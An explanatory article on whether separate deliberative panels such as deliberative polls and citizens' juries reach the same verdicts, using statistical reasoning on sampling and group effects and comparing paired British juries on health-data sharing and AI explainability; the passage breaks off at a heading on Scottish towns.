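# Do independent deliberative panels reach the same verdict on the same question?

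## What is a deliberative panel, and what would count as the same verdict?

A deliberative panel is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by some kind of lottery, who learn about a public question, discuss it and give a judgment on it. Governments, universities and companies have held panels on abortion law, crime, electricity supply, city budgets and the behaviour of chatbots. The rationale is that most people have given most policy questions very little attention, so an ordinary opinion poll mainly collects first impressions. A panel should show what people think once they have looked into the matter.

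Organisers then announce a verdict, which may be an average rating, a majority vote or a list of recommendations. They usually base it on one panel. If the invitations had gone to other addresses, would a different group of people have reached the same verdict?

The answer now matters to artificial intelligence researchers because some of them use deliberated verdicts as a standard for judging models. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares the opinion changes that chatbots produced on 65 policy proposals with the changes in earlier deliberative polls. When a model departs from such a standard, the model may be misleading its users, or the standard may have come from an unusual panel.

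### Polls, juries and assemblies

The deliberative poll is the format closest to survey research. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford University, devised it in 1988, and the first one took place in Manchester in April 1994, on crime. According to Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions*, interviewers questioned a random sample of 869 British voters about crime policy, then invited them to a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later, offering a hotel room, £50 and the prospect of appearing on television. 301 of them came. The organisers supplied a booklet with the main proposals and the arguments on each side. On Saturday the participants spent three and a half hours in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, three hours questioning experts, and another hour in their groups. On Sunday they spent two hours with members of parliament from the three main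 parties, followed by a final hour of discussion. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire as at the first interview, which included 49 items on policy.

Participants in a deliberative poll answer questions in confidence, and researchers later calculate the averages and percentages that outsiders call the verdict. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, are emphatic that the poll does not reach a verdict as a jury does. Participants don't vote or draft a statement, and small groups have to agree only on which questions to put to the experts.

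A citizens' jury is smaller, and its members have to produce something together. *Do consumer voices in health‐care citizens' juries matter?* (Krinks, Kendall and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual size as 12 to 24 people, who question expert witnesses for three to five days and then reach a consensus or vote. Many recent juries are larger and run longer. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) describes one held in 2023 on AI in Australian health care. The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households. Just over 100 people replied, according to Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023*, and an algorithm picked about 30 of them to match the population on gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. The jurors spent 15 days online, watching experts' videos and exchanging views, and 28 of them then met in Sydney for three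 days to write recommendations and vote on them. An algorithm can balance a jury on traits like age and education, but it can do little about other differences between people who reply to such an invitation and people who don't.

Citizens' assemblies are the more intensive form of panel, and governments often convene them. The first met in British Columbia in 2004 to consider a new electoral system. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 report by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), describes the usual course. Members first learn from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue, and often read submissions from the wider public. They then weigh the options in facilitated discussion and vote on final recommendations, most commonly by majority. A minority report often records the views that lost. Because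 the meetings are spread over many weekends, members can ask for more evidence and witnesses. This is good practice, but two assemblies with an identical brief could hear different evidence because their members requested it.

The names are slippery. Several British events that went by the name of assembly were juries by design, and Česnulaitytė reclassified them. Her figures, which cover only exercises that public authorities commissioned and that met face to face for at least a day, give a sense of the proportions:

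| Format | Average members per panel | Average days of meetings | Exercises (separate panels) | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | 14 (15) | Survey answers and how they changed |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 | 115 (168) | Joint recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 6 (6) | Detailed joint recommendations |

### Fishkin's claim as a prediction

Fishkin wrote in a 1991 book, quoted in Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, that a deliberative poll "models what the public would think" given a better opportunity to weigh the issues. Fishkin and Luskin later expressed the same idea in experimental terms, wanting some assurance that they would see the same results if they could put the whole public through the same treatment. Fishkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, still write of inferring what an entire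 population would think under "similarly good conditions". Frost and colleagues report that advocates of juries make a similar claim about juries' recommendations, but concede that a smaller group has a weaker claim to represent everyone.

This is a claim about a quantity, and it has a consequence that anyone can test. Let μ be the average support for some proposal that a whole population would show after going through a given procedure. The first panel's verdict is then V₁ = μ + e₁, where e₁ is that panel's error. A second panel from the same population, going through the same procedure, gives V₂ = μ + e₂. Subtract one from the other and μ drops out:

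V₁ − V₂ = e₁ − e₂

The two verdicts can differ only because of error. If the errors are small enough for a single verdict to be worth publishing, the two verdicts must be close. If they are far apart, at least one panel was a bad guide to the public, and an organiser who ran only one panel can't tell whether it was theirs.

Disagreement between two panels can refute the claim, but agreement doesn't establish that the conditions were good. If the briefing booklet favors one side, that bias is part of the procedure and therefore part of μ, so both panels will reproduce it.

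Fishkin and Luskin rest their case on random sampling, which lets a researcher attach a margin of error to the result. That margin covers the chance involved in who gets invited, but it does not obviously cover the effects of the discussion that follows. Participants influence one another, so one persuasive member or one weak answer from an expert can shift everyone at a table together, which would not happen among people who never met.

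Fishkin and his colleagues do not always claim so much. In *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, a response to a sceptical political scientist, they wrote that they should claim only that such deliberation bears on "what we might hope for" from citizens who had informed themselves and argued things over before they voted or answered a poll. A second panel could contradict the first without refuting this weaker claim, but the claim also gives a minister much less reason to act on a panel's result.

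Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, define a person's "full-consideration" attitude as the one that person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, and they admit that nobody can observe it. A weekend of deliberation presumably moves people part of the way toward it. Two panels could therefore be moving toward the same attitudes but report different numbers because one had moved further. That difference would cast doubt on the precision of either verdict, but not on its direction.

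### Four senses of "the same"

Suppose a city is considering a charge on cars that enter the centre at rush hour, and two panels discuss the proposal. Support rises from 42% to 54% in Panel A and from 36% to 48% in Panel B.

The panels agree on the *shift*, the change in support from before deliberation to after, because both moved 12 points towards the charge. They are six points apart on the *level*, the support at the end. They disagree on the *majority side*, and a newspaper would report that one panel backed the charge and the other rejected it. If Panel B had started at 63% and fallen to 54%, it would have matched Panel A on level and majority side but moved in the opposite direction.

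Fourth, panels may or may not produce the same *written recommendations*, with the same reasons for them. Suppose both panels are juries and both approve the charge. One wants cleaner air and insists on exempting disabled drivers, while the other wants money for buses and rejects any exemptions. Their votes would match, but the city would still not know which scheme to build. Comparing such texts takes judgment, and the vaguer the wording, the easier it is to find a match. Deliberative polls produce no joint text, so their results have to be compared numerically.

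In real results, too, a large shift in opinion can leave the majority in place while a smaller one reverses it. *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports the results of a British poll from January 2010. Support for making politicians disclose all their dealings with lobbyists fell 30 points, from 89% to 59%, but remained a majority. Support for a referendum on leaving the European Union fell 15 points, from 60% to 45%, and the majority changed sides.

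Even the level of support depends on the choice of measure. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, sponsored a deliberative poll across 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, while the average answer on the 0-to-10 scale rose only from 6.81 to 7.25, according to *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab*. The lab's summary also lists a ban on earning money from spaces with repeated bullying among the harsher penalties that participants "declined to endorse", although 54% supported it. If organisers can read a narrow majority as a refusal, two panels with identical numbers could be reported as reaching different verdicts.

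Fishkin's claim about "what the public would think" seems to concern the level of opinion. But in its own short description, the lab says that the *changes* in opinion represent the conclusions the public would reach, which confuses the level with the shift. One reasonable argument for caring about the shift is that people who accept the invitation tend to be a little older, better educated and more interested than those who decline, so a panel may start with slightly unrepresentative opinions and still move as the public would. However, the starting point also limits the shift, since someone who already rates a proposal at 10 cannot rate it higher. A government deciding whether to legislate will mostly care about the majority and the conditions attached to it.

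### Three ways to repeat a panel

The cleanest test compares matched panels, which are separate panels drawn from one population at about the same time and given the same question, materials and procedure. They differ only in their members and in what happens during discussion. A gap between their verdicts therefore measures error as defined in the equation above. Comparing them does not test whether the materials were fair, or whether the verdict would be the same a year later or in another country.

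They are also scarce where they would be most useful. The 14 deliberative polls in Česnulaitytė's count amounted to 15 panels, and each of the six assemblies was a single panel. Many deliberative polls have a control group, a separate sample that answers the questionnaire without deliberating. The 2021 American poll on climate and energy had 962 deliberators and 661 controls. Controls help researchers separate the effect of deliberation from that of the month's news. They can't replace a second panel, because people who never deliberated can't show what another set of deliberators would have concluded.

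Organisers can also convene a new panel from the same population later. If its verdict matches the first after several years, that is fairly strong evidence, since the verdict held despite different participants and intervening events. A mismatch is hard to interpret, because the first verdict may have been a fluke or the public may have changed its mind for good reasons. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their set of proposals because the relevant information had changed since the latest poll. Control groups at both dates help a little by showing how opinion changed without deliberation. Returning to the *original* participants, as the organisers of the 2021 climate poll did after a year, instead tests whether people keep the views they form.

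Panels in different populations are the most common kind of comparison and the weakest test of the claim. Each public has its own μ, so nothing Fishkin says requires Brazil and Japan to agree, and whether a difference between them is a fault depends on what one thinks a verdict is for. Agreement between countries is still interesting, because it suggests that the arguments persuade people in more than one political culture. But it is weak evidence of this when almost any jury would reach the same conclusion. The Australian jury of 2023 welcomed clinical uses of AI on condition of strong governance, as Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024) report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* An Irish jury of 24 people, which met from September to December 2024, called for strong legislation and regulation of AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator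 sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). These verdicts look similar, although the Australians had a narrower question, about detecting and diagnosing disease. But it is hard to imagine any jury asking for weak governance. A sharper comparison would have both juries rule on the same specific use, such as whether software may read a scan without a doctor.

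## How often would two panels disagree by chance alone?

Two matched panels will almost never report exactly the same number, because each verdict contains some error. Part of the error comes from the lottery, which may happen to draw unusual people. Part comes from how members are split into discussion groups, since some groups get a persuasive talker. The rest comes from conditions the whole panel shares. Everyone hears the same witnesses in the same week, so one brilliant witness or alarming headline can move the entire panel.

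Suppose n people sit in G discussion groups. Let W be the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) among people in the same group, B the variance that the groups add, and E the variance that the event adds. If the three are independent of one another,

between-panel variance = E + B/G + W/n

| Part | What differs from one panel to the next | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|
| W/n | Which people the lottery drew | More members |
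| B/G | Who sat together, and what they said | More groups |
| E | Witnesses, lead facilitators, the week's news | Only more panels |

Doubling a panel's size by adding tables halves the last two terms of the equation but does not change E. Averaging the verdicts of several panels reduces all three terms.

Matched panels share any bias in who turns up, just as they share a slanted briefing booklet, so the equation does not include it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organisers invited 968 people to the American part of Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots, and 393 took part. If those 393 think differently from the people who stayed away, a bigger panel recruited in the same way would not correct the bias. Panels can also share standardised facilitation. Software moderated the small groups in that forum, so any effect it had on opinion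 was roughly the same everywhere and would not make two panels disagree.

### The luck of the draw

Take the lottery on its own first, with the crudest kind of verdict, a majority vote. Suppose 60% of a public would say yes after deliberation, and a jury of 17 comes from that public at random. The chance of at least nine yes votes is the sum, for k from 9 to 17, of

C(17, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of 17. It comes to 0.80. A second jury has the same chance, and the two land on opposite sides if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse:

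2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.32

So about a third of such pairs would contradict each other, on a question where the public leans 60 to 40 and with nobody having done anything wrong. The same arithmetic gives the chance of opposite majorities for other panels:

| Public support after deliberation | 17 members | 99 members | 393 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 49% | 45% | 34% |
| 55% | 45% | 27% | 5% |
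| 60% | 32% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 70% | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last column uses the size of Meta's American panel, the smallest of the four polls that Hewitt and colleagues used. At 60% support, a panel of that size practically never gets the majority wrong. At 52%, two such panels disagree about a third of the time, and getting that rate below 5% would take roughly 2,400 members per panel.

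Results this close do occur. Chang and colleagues report that 50.7% of the American participants would let any chatbot give answers that some people find offensive, so long as users know about it. If exactly 50.7% of the whole public agreed, a second panel of 393 would have about a 39% chance of having only a minority in favor.

Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, prove more general results about how large a random panel has to be. Starting from Fishkin's standard, they find that the required size does not depend on the population. For a panel choosing a site for a single facility, the chance of a wildly wrong choice falls exponentially as the panel grows, but halving the error takes about four times as many people. For a panel dividing a budget, the required size also grows with the number of projects, which suggests that a jury writing a detailed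 package needs more members than one answering yes or no.

These theorems, however, cover only the W/n term. In the model, members arrive with fixed preferences and don't change each other's minds, and the panel settles on something close to the best choice for its own members.

### What discussion groups add

Discussion makes the answers of people at the same table more alike, even if they were assigned to it by lottery. *Individually Randomized Group-Treatment Trials*, a methods page from the US National Institutes of Health, warns medical researchers of the same effect. Patients randomly assigned to therapy groups may start out uncorrelated and become correlated as treatment goes on.

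Statisticians measure the resemblance by the intraclass correlation, which in the notation above is B/(B + W). The loss of precision is the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

where m is the number of people in a group. It is the factor by which B/G + W/n exceeds the variance that the same number of unconnected people would produce. Stanford's online platform uses small groups of ten, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, a page from the centre that houses Fishkin's lab. With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. A panel of 393 is then worth about 271 unconnected people, since 393/1.45 = 271. The chance of opposite majorities rises from 34% to 38% when public support is 52%, and from 5% to 9% when it is 55%.

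If a jury of 17 deliberates at one table and the correlation is again 0.05, the design effect is 1.8. The chance that two such juries contradict each other at 60% support then rises from 32% to 39%.

The 0.05 is only an illustration. NIH gives 0.01 to 0.05 as the usual range in public health trials, while *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20. For groups of ten, values from 0 to 0.20 give design effects from 1 to 2.8. Evidence from deliberation itself is mixed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found that online groups tended to move towards whatever position their members voiced. But in the experiments that J-PAL's *The Effect of Discussion Group Composition on Policy Preferences* summarises, group opinion influenced individuals on only 4 of 34 questions.

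An organiser who can pay for more participants should add tables and keep them small. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the same advice for trials in classrooms and hospital departments, where the number of clusters usually matters more than their size. At a correlation of 0.05, ten tables can never provide more information than 10/0.05 = 200 independent participants, however many people sit at each table.

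The formula also assumes that each person stayed in one group throughout. Goyal and colleagues report that people in Meta's forums joined up to four sessions, and that the platform assigned them to rooms at the start of each. Reshuffling spreads each group's influence more thinly across the panel, so 1.45 is a rough guide at best for these polls.

### The gap between two averages

Deliberative polls usually report average ratings on a 0-to-10 scale. To judge a gap between two panels' averages, a researcher needs its standard error, which is the typical gap that chance alone would produce.

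Chang and colleagues do not print standard deviations, so the calculation has to borrow one. Luskin and colleagues describe 0.245 on a 0-to-1 scale as a middling spread of opinion within a group, or about 2.5 points out of 10. For one panel of 393, the standard error of the average is then

2.5/√393 = 0.126

before any allowance for groups, and

0.126 × √1.45 = 0.152

after it. The errors of two separate panels are independent, so their variances add:

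√(0.152² + 0.152²) = 0.215

About 95% of pairs would fall within 1.96 × 0.215 = 0.42 points of each other. Two single-table juries of 17 could easily differ by more than two points.

Comparing shifts instead of levels probably doesn't reduce chance disagreement much, even though each person serves as their own baseline. In the 2023 forum, Goyal and colleagues found a typical correlation of −0.56 between where participants started and how far they moved. This implies individual changes were about as spread out as the opinions, so 0.42 is a reasonable yardstick for shifts too.

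American support for having informational chatbots favour predictable answers rose from 7.38 to 7.67, and Chang and colleagues mark this rise of 0.29 as statistically significant. But with the assumed spread and the allowance for groups, the rise is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If a second panel showed no shift, the difference between the two panels would still be within the range that chance allows.

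### Why error bars leave out the event

The significance marks in that report come from t-tests, which ordinarily treat every participant as independent. A more careful analyst could correct for the discussion groups, but correcting for the effect of the event itself is harder because there was only one event.

Researchers estimate a variance from how much repeated cases differ. One panel supplies hundreds of people and dozens of groups, but a witness who moves all of them up by half a point doesn't change the differences among them. The average rises by half a point, and its error bar stays as narrow as before. NIH describes an equivalent problem in a trial where a single therapist treats everyone. A charismatic therapist could make a useless treatment look effective, and no analysis could separate the therapist's effect from the treatment's. *Impact of resistance training intensity on body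 composition and nutritional intake*, a commentary on an exercise trial with one group of women per training programme, calls this design a fatal flaw because it left "zero degrees of freedom" for estimating how much groups vary. An organiser who holds one panel has the same problem with E.

Election polls also have errors that random sampling does not explain. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) lists question wording, question order and people's unwillingness to respond among the sources. Pollsters can eventually check their estimates against an election result, but there is no equivalent check for a deliberative panel because the whole public never deliberates.

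A single panel cannot show how large E might be, and the nearest evidence comes from other social science. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) drew on 86 published studies of how results vary and found that differences in study design moved results at least as much as sampling did. *Competition and moral behavior* randomly assigned participants to 45 experimental designs that all tested the same hypothesis. Its measure of scatter in the results was 181, whereas sampling error alone would have given about 44.

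Those designs were made to differ, whereas matched panels share a briefing booklet and a timetable, so E is presumably smaller for them. If the event still added as much variance as the draw and the groups together, the standard error of the gap between two panels of 393 would rise from 0.215 to 0.30, and the range covering 95% of pairs would widen from 0.42 points to 0.6. Even for panels of unlimited size, that range would be 0.42 points.

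### Before calling two verdicts different

Opposite majorities alone are weak evidence that two panels really disagree. If 12 of 17 jurors say yes in one town and 7 of 17 in another, the gap is 29 percentage points, but random selection of jurors can readily produce a gap of up to 33. Finding no significant difference between two small juries is also weak evidence that they agree.

To show that two panels disagreed, a researcher has to test the difference between their shifts. It isn't enough that one shift was statistically significant and the other was not. The test requires the spread of answers in each panel and a record of who sat with whom, but published reports often give only averages. Two matched panels would also be expected to show about two "significant" gaps by chance over the 44 opinion questions of the 2023 forum, so a researcher should say in advance which questions count,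 or compare the number of significant gaps with the number expected by chance.

A gap that passes this test is larger than the draw and the groups can explain, but it may still come from the event. Two matched panels give a very imprecise estimate of the between-panel variance, (V₁ − V₂)²/2. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from under half to about thirty times the estimated one. With ten panels, that range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Pooling many questions from one pair of panels helps less than it seems to, because the same people answered all of them after the same weekend.

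The problem is worse when the two panels come from different countries or use different booklets. With only one panel on each side, a researcher can't separate the effect of that difference from whatever was peculiar to each event. To attribute a gap to the two publics, the researcher would need several panels from each, enough to see how much panels from the same public differ.

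## Do matched panels in one country reach the same verdict?

Matched panels are rare, but a few British researchers have run them on a small scale as *jury pairs*, in which two citizens' juries with no members in common consider the same question, hear the same witnesses and follow the same timetable. In *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*, Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran one pair in Greater Manchester, partly to use the second jury as a check on the first.

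Each jury had 18 people, chosen from 355 eligible applicants and paid for three days. Most of the applicants had answered an advertisement on a jobs website. The juries matched the population on gender, age, ethnicity and education. They also matched a national survey on whether the benefits of sharing data outweigh the harm to privacy. Nine members of Jury 1 and ten of Jury 2 leaned towards sharing when they applied. One person left each jury after the first day, leaving 17 on each.

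That last quota should make the two juries slightly more likely to agree than juries picked purely by lottery, because it stops the draw from filling one jury with people who worry about privacy and the other with people who don't.

Jurors had to imagine that a National Health Service (NHS) body wanted to link records from family doctors and hospitals, with names removed, for research and checking the quality of care. A doctor explained what the records contain, and an official from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, explained the law. A researcher then argued for wider use of the records, a privacy campaigner argued for more patient control, and an ethicist presented both arguments. Jurors spent more than half their time deliberating.

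### The votes on patient records

On the second afternoon, Jury 1 voted 17–0 to let the NHS body create the linked records, and Jury 2 voted 13–4 in favour. The juries then considered whether the body could simply publish its plans or had to give patients a choice. Jury 1 favoured a choice by 9–8 and Jury 2 by 12–5. Both juries preferred an opt-out system to an opt-in one, Jury 1 by 16–1 and Jury 2 by 12–5.

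The majorities matched on all three votes, but Jury 2 was more protective of patients each time. This may reflect a real difference in outlook, but chance could also explain it. If you shuffled the 34 ballots from the first question and dealt them into two piles of 17, all four "no" votes would land in the same pile about one time in ten.

Tully and colleagues report that 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the data for research, based on a questionnaire from the final afternoon. This makes the juries look closer than the 17–0 and 13–4 votes do. Nobody ticked a plain "no" on the questionnaire, although one member of Jury 1 and two of Jury 2 wrote in their own answers. The number of outright opponents in Jury 2 had fallen from four to none in about a day, so the size of the gap between the juries depended on when the organisers asked.

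The same questionnaire asked who should have access to the records. Jurors had also answered it on the first morning, which gives both levels and shifts:

| Proposed user and purpose | Jury 1: yes votes of 17, before → after | Jury 2: yes votes of 17, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 10 → 15 | 7 → 17 |
| NHS staff researching prescribing | 15 → 15 | 14 → 17 |
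| University staff researching prescribing | 9 → 15 | 14 → 14 |
| Local authority planning care homes | 4 → 10 | 6 → 6 |
| Private company comparing hospitals' death rates | 5 → 10 | 1 → 6 |
| Insurer setting premiums | 2 → 3 | 0 → 1 |
| Drug company exploring a new treatment | 7 → 12 | 5 → 10 |

The two juries' final majorities match on five of the seven uses. On the other two, the local authority and the private company, 10 of 17 members of Jury 1 would grant access, but only 6 of 17 in Jury 2 would. An NHS body that wanted to open the records to council planners would have had public backing if it had consulted only Jury 1, but not if it had consulted only Jury 2.

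The two splits arose in different ways. On the private company, both juries gained five supporters, but Jury 1 had started with five and Jury 2 with one, so more than half of Jury 1 ended in favour and less than half of Jury 2 did. On the local authority, Jury 2 began with more supporters than Jury 1, but its total stayed the same while Jury 1's changed. Three members of Jury 2 came to support the idea and three turned against it.

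Neither split is good evidence that the juries really differed. Randomly dividing the 34 answers on either question between the juries would produce a gap of four votes or more about 30% of the time.

Tully and colleagues describe Jury 2 as the more cautious of the two, and it was more cautious in the three votes and about most outside users. But all 17 of its members would let NHS staff use the records for both purposes, while Jury 1 was two members short of unanimity on each. Jury 2 seems to have distinguished more sharply between the NHS and outside users, which "cautious" doesn't quite describe. The juries gave very similar reasons. Both wanted users to show a clear public benefit, explain why they needed these particular records and have a good history of protecting data.

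### A second pair, in Manchester and York

Connected Health Cities (2017), a government-funded programme for using health data in the north of England, commissioned another pair in November 2016. The match was looser. The Manchester jury came from the north-west and the York jury, a week later, from Yorkshire and the north-east. Otherwise the two followed the same four-day programme, with 18 members each. They judged four uses that the programme was already planning and four that companies might request, answering yes, no or unsure:

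| Proposed use of the data | Manchester: yes votes of 18, before → after | York: yes votes of 18, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Helping paramedics spot strokes | 15 → 17 | 15 → 18 |
| Identifying frail elderly patients who need extra care | 16 → 9 | 14 → 13 |
| Improving care for alcohol-related problems | 12 → 13 | 11 → 16 |
| Planning demand for emergency departments | 13 → 10 | 13 → 13 |
| Drug company studying prescribing for diabetes | 8 → 13 | 10 → 14 |
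| Software company training AI to help diagnose sepsis | 8 → 15 | 5 → 15 |
| Developer of a fitness app | 2 → 1 | 5 → 1 |
| Health club chain assessing heart attack risk | 5 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

The two juries agreed closely on commercial uses. Each ended with 15 votes for the sepsis software, one for the fitness app and none for the health club, though they had started some way apart on the first two. Both would also have given a drug company the data it wanted.

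The frailty project is the exception. Support in Manchester fell from 16 to 9, with six against and three unsure, while York barely moved. Connected Health Cities listed as a key finding that a majority of both juries supported all four planned uses, but nine out of 18 is not a majority. Chance could again explain the four-vote gap between the juries, which would appear in about 30% of deals. Still, the case shows that a verdict near the halfway line can depend on a single vote, since one more supporter in Manchester would have made the claim true.

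The Manchester jurors objected to particular projects, not to data sharing in general. By the end, all 18 were willing to let medical researchers use their anonymised records, compared with 15 in York. Comparing the juries only on general willingness to share data would have reversed their ranking.

Jurors also voted on the most important reasons for their answers, and the juries agreed less on these. The Manchester jurors' main objection to the planned uses was that nobody would fund whatever the research recommended, followed by the concern that the work might stigmatise some communities or spread services unfairly. York's jurors worried most that the public might not know about or support the projects, and that data might leak when organisations linked medical records with social care records. A programme following Manchester's advice would have tried to secure money for implementation,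 while one following York's would have worked on publicity and security. On commercial uses, both juries' main objection was that companies would profit without any clear benefit to the public.

The four juries on health data can also be compared with one another, though the organisers worded the proposals differently each time. All four would let a drug company have data for a medical purpose, by majorities ranging from 10 out of 17 to 14 out of 18. None gave the insurer, the fitness app or the health club more than three votes. This agreement is better evidence of a stable public view than either pair offers alone, because it held across different proposals as well as different people.

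### How big are the gaps, taken together?

Single votes in juries this small are too noisy to settle much, but the two pairs judged 15 uses between them. The dealing exercise extends easily to all of these. If a pair has N jurors and K of them vote yes, then dealing the ballots at random into two equal piles produces an average squared gap of

K(N − K)/(N − 1)

For the local authority, K is 16 and N is 34, so the expected squared gap is 16 × 18/33 = 8.7. The actual gap was four votes, so the squared gap was 16, or 1.8 times the expected value. If something had swayed one jury as a whole, such as a dominant member or a bad answer from a witness, ratios like this should average well above 1.

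They average 1.37 for the seven uses in Greater Manchester and 0.80 for the seven in Manchester and York, excluding the health club, which nobody supported. The average for all 14 is 1.08, which means the juries differed about as much as two random halves of the same group would.

This result is encouraging for people who rely on juries, but the estimate is rough. Only 70 people were asked the 14 questions, so the questions aren't 14 independent tests. The true ratio could plausibly be as low as one half or above 2. That range includes 1.8, the design effect for 17 people at one table when their answers have a correlation of 0.05.

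The test also cannot detect the effect of anything the two juries in a pair shared. Both heard the same witnesses and had the same lead facilitator, Kyle Bozentko of the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that developed the method. A separate organiser repeating the exercise from scratch would probably have picked other witnesses, and the verdicts could then have differed more.

The majorities of the two juries in a pair agreed on 12 of the 15 uses. On each of the other three, at least one jury was within two votes of an even split, as one would expect with small samples.

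### Levels repeated better than shifts

Both pairs recorded opinions before and after, so the correlation between the juries' results can show whether level or shift carries over better from one jury to the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that one jury's results could be predicted exactly from the other's by rescaling them and adding a constant, and 0 would mean that the other's results didn't help.

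For final levels, the correlation across uses is 0.94 in the first pair and 0.97 in the second, so the uses Jury 1 liked most closely predicted those Jury 2 liked. For shifts, the correlation is only 0.09 in the first pair but 0.82 in the second.

Part of the reason is that the uses vary so much in popularity. Support ranged from almost nobody to everybody, so a few chance votes could not change the ranking much. The shifts varied less, and each one includes chance variation in both the starting vote and the final vote. On university research on prescribing, for example, Jury 1 went from 9 votes to 15, while Jury 2 stayed at 14. The shifts differed by six votes because the juries started five votes apart and finished one apart.

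The juries in each pair agreed more consistently on the direction of change in support than on its size. Both juries moved the same way on 11 of the 15 uses, and one jury had no net change on the other four. The first pair is a weak test of this agreement because neither jury lost net support for any use. The second pair is more informative because support rose for some uses and fell for others, and the two juries mostly agreed on which.

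Over all 15 uses, the gaps between paired juries totalled 31 votes before deliberation and 29 after it. If hearing the same arguments moves people towards the same considered view, the gaps should shrink. This test is a bit unfair on deliberation, because even two juries from a public with perfectly settled views would differ by chance, and the starting gaps were already about as small as chance allows. Still, I see no sign in these figures that a jury's final answer depends less on luck than its first one, and the final answer's advantage, if it has one, is that the jurors know more when they give it.

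### The juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2019 many of the same researchers used two juries to study how much accuracy people would give up in an artificial intelligence system to get an explanation of its decisions. The ICO needed to know this because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. According to the Jefferson Center, 18 people met in Coventry from 18 to 22 February, and another 18 met in Manchester the following week.

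Both juries heard the same presentations, from four experts on the first two days and a fifth on how the systems would work in practice. Each juror then chose between three imaginary systems in each of four situations: diagnosing a stroke, matching a donated kidney to a patient, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes System A as 75% accurate with a full explanation, System B as 85% accurate with a partial one, and System C as 95% accurate with none.

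van der Veer and colleagues intended the pair to strengthen the findings through a systematic comparison of the juries, but their main results combine all 36 votes:

| Situation | System A | System B | System C | By jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | Both had a large majority for C |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | Both had a large majority for C |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | Manchester 6, 6, 6; Coventry 1, 14, 3 |
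| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | "Comparable" in the two juries |

The combined figures are enough to show that both juries reached the same verdict in the two medical cases. Only five people didn't choose System C for strokes, so even if all five had been in one jury, that jury would still have backed it by 13 votes to 5. For kidneys, the closest possible split is 15 to 3. HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, a project page from the Manchester research centre involved, confirms that both juries strongly favoured accuracy in these cases. None of the 36 jurors thought that AI decisions needed an explanation in every context, so the juries must have agreed on that more general point too.

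The combined votes on criminal justice leave more room for disagreement between the juries. No system got half of the votes, and A led B by only two, so the juries could have had quite similar results and still put different systems first. Such results could reasonably be called "comparable", but a regulator might still have drawn different conclusions from different juries.

Recruitment is the only situation where van der Veer and colleagues point to a difference between the juries. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle system, which was fairly accurate and gave a partial explanation. The Manchester jurors split evenly, with six choosing each system. An employer would have got clear guidance from the Coventry jury but none from the Manchester jury.

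Dealing the 36 ballots at random between the two panels would produce a split at least this uneven on the middle system slightly under 2% of the time, which is significant by the usual test. But this was the most uneven of four results, and at least one of four independent results would be this unusual by chance about 7% of the time. The split is therefore not very strong evidence of disagreement, though it is the strongest single sign of it in any of the three pairs.

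Whether the two juries reached the same verdict depends on the measure. The systems that jurors selected had an average accuracy of 85% in Manchester and 86% in Coventry, which would suggest a successful replication. But the juries differed in how far their members agreed with one another, and only one of them reached a verdict by majority.

Combining the votes hides the difference between the two juries. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute said that in the recruitment and criminal justice cases jurors mostly thought explanations mattered and tended to choose System A or B. This is accurate for the 36 jurors together, but a third of the Manchester jurors would have given up explanations to get the best shortlist. Pooling two small groups is a sensible way to get a steadier estimate, provided that readers can also see the separate results, because the pooled result leaves out most of what the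 organisers could learn from repeating the exercise.

### Three Scottish towns

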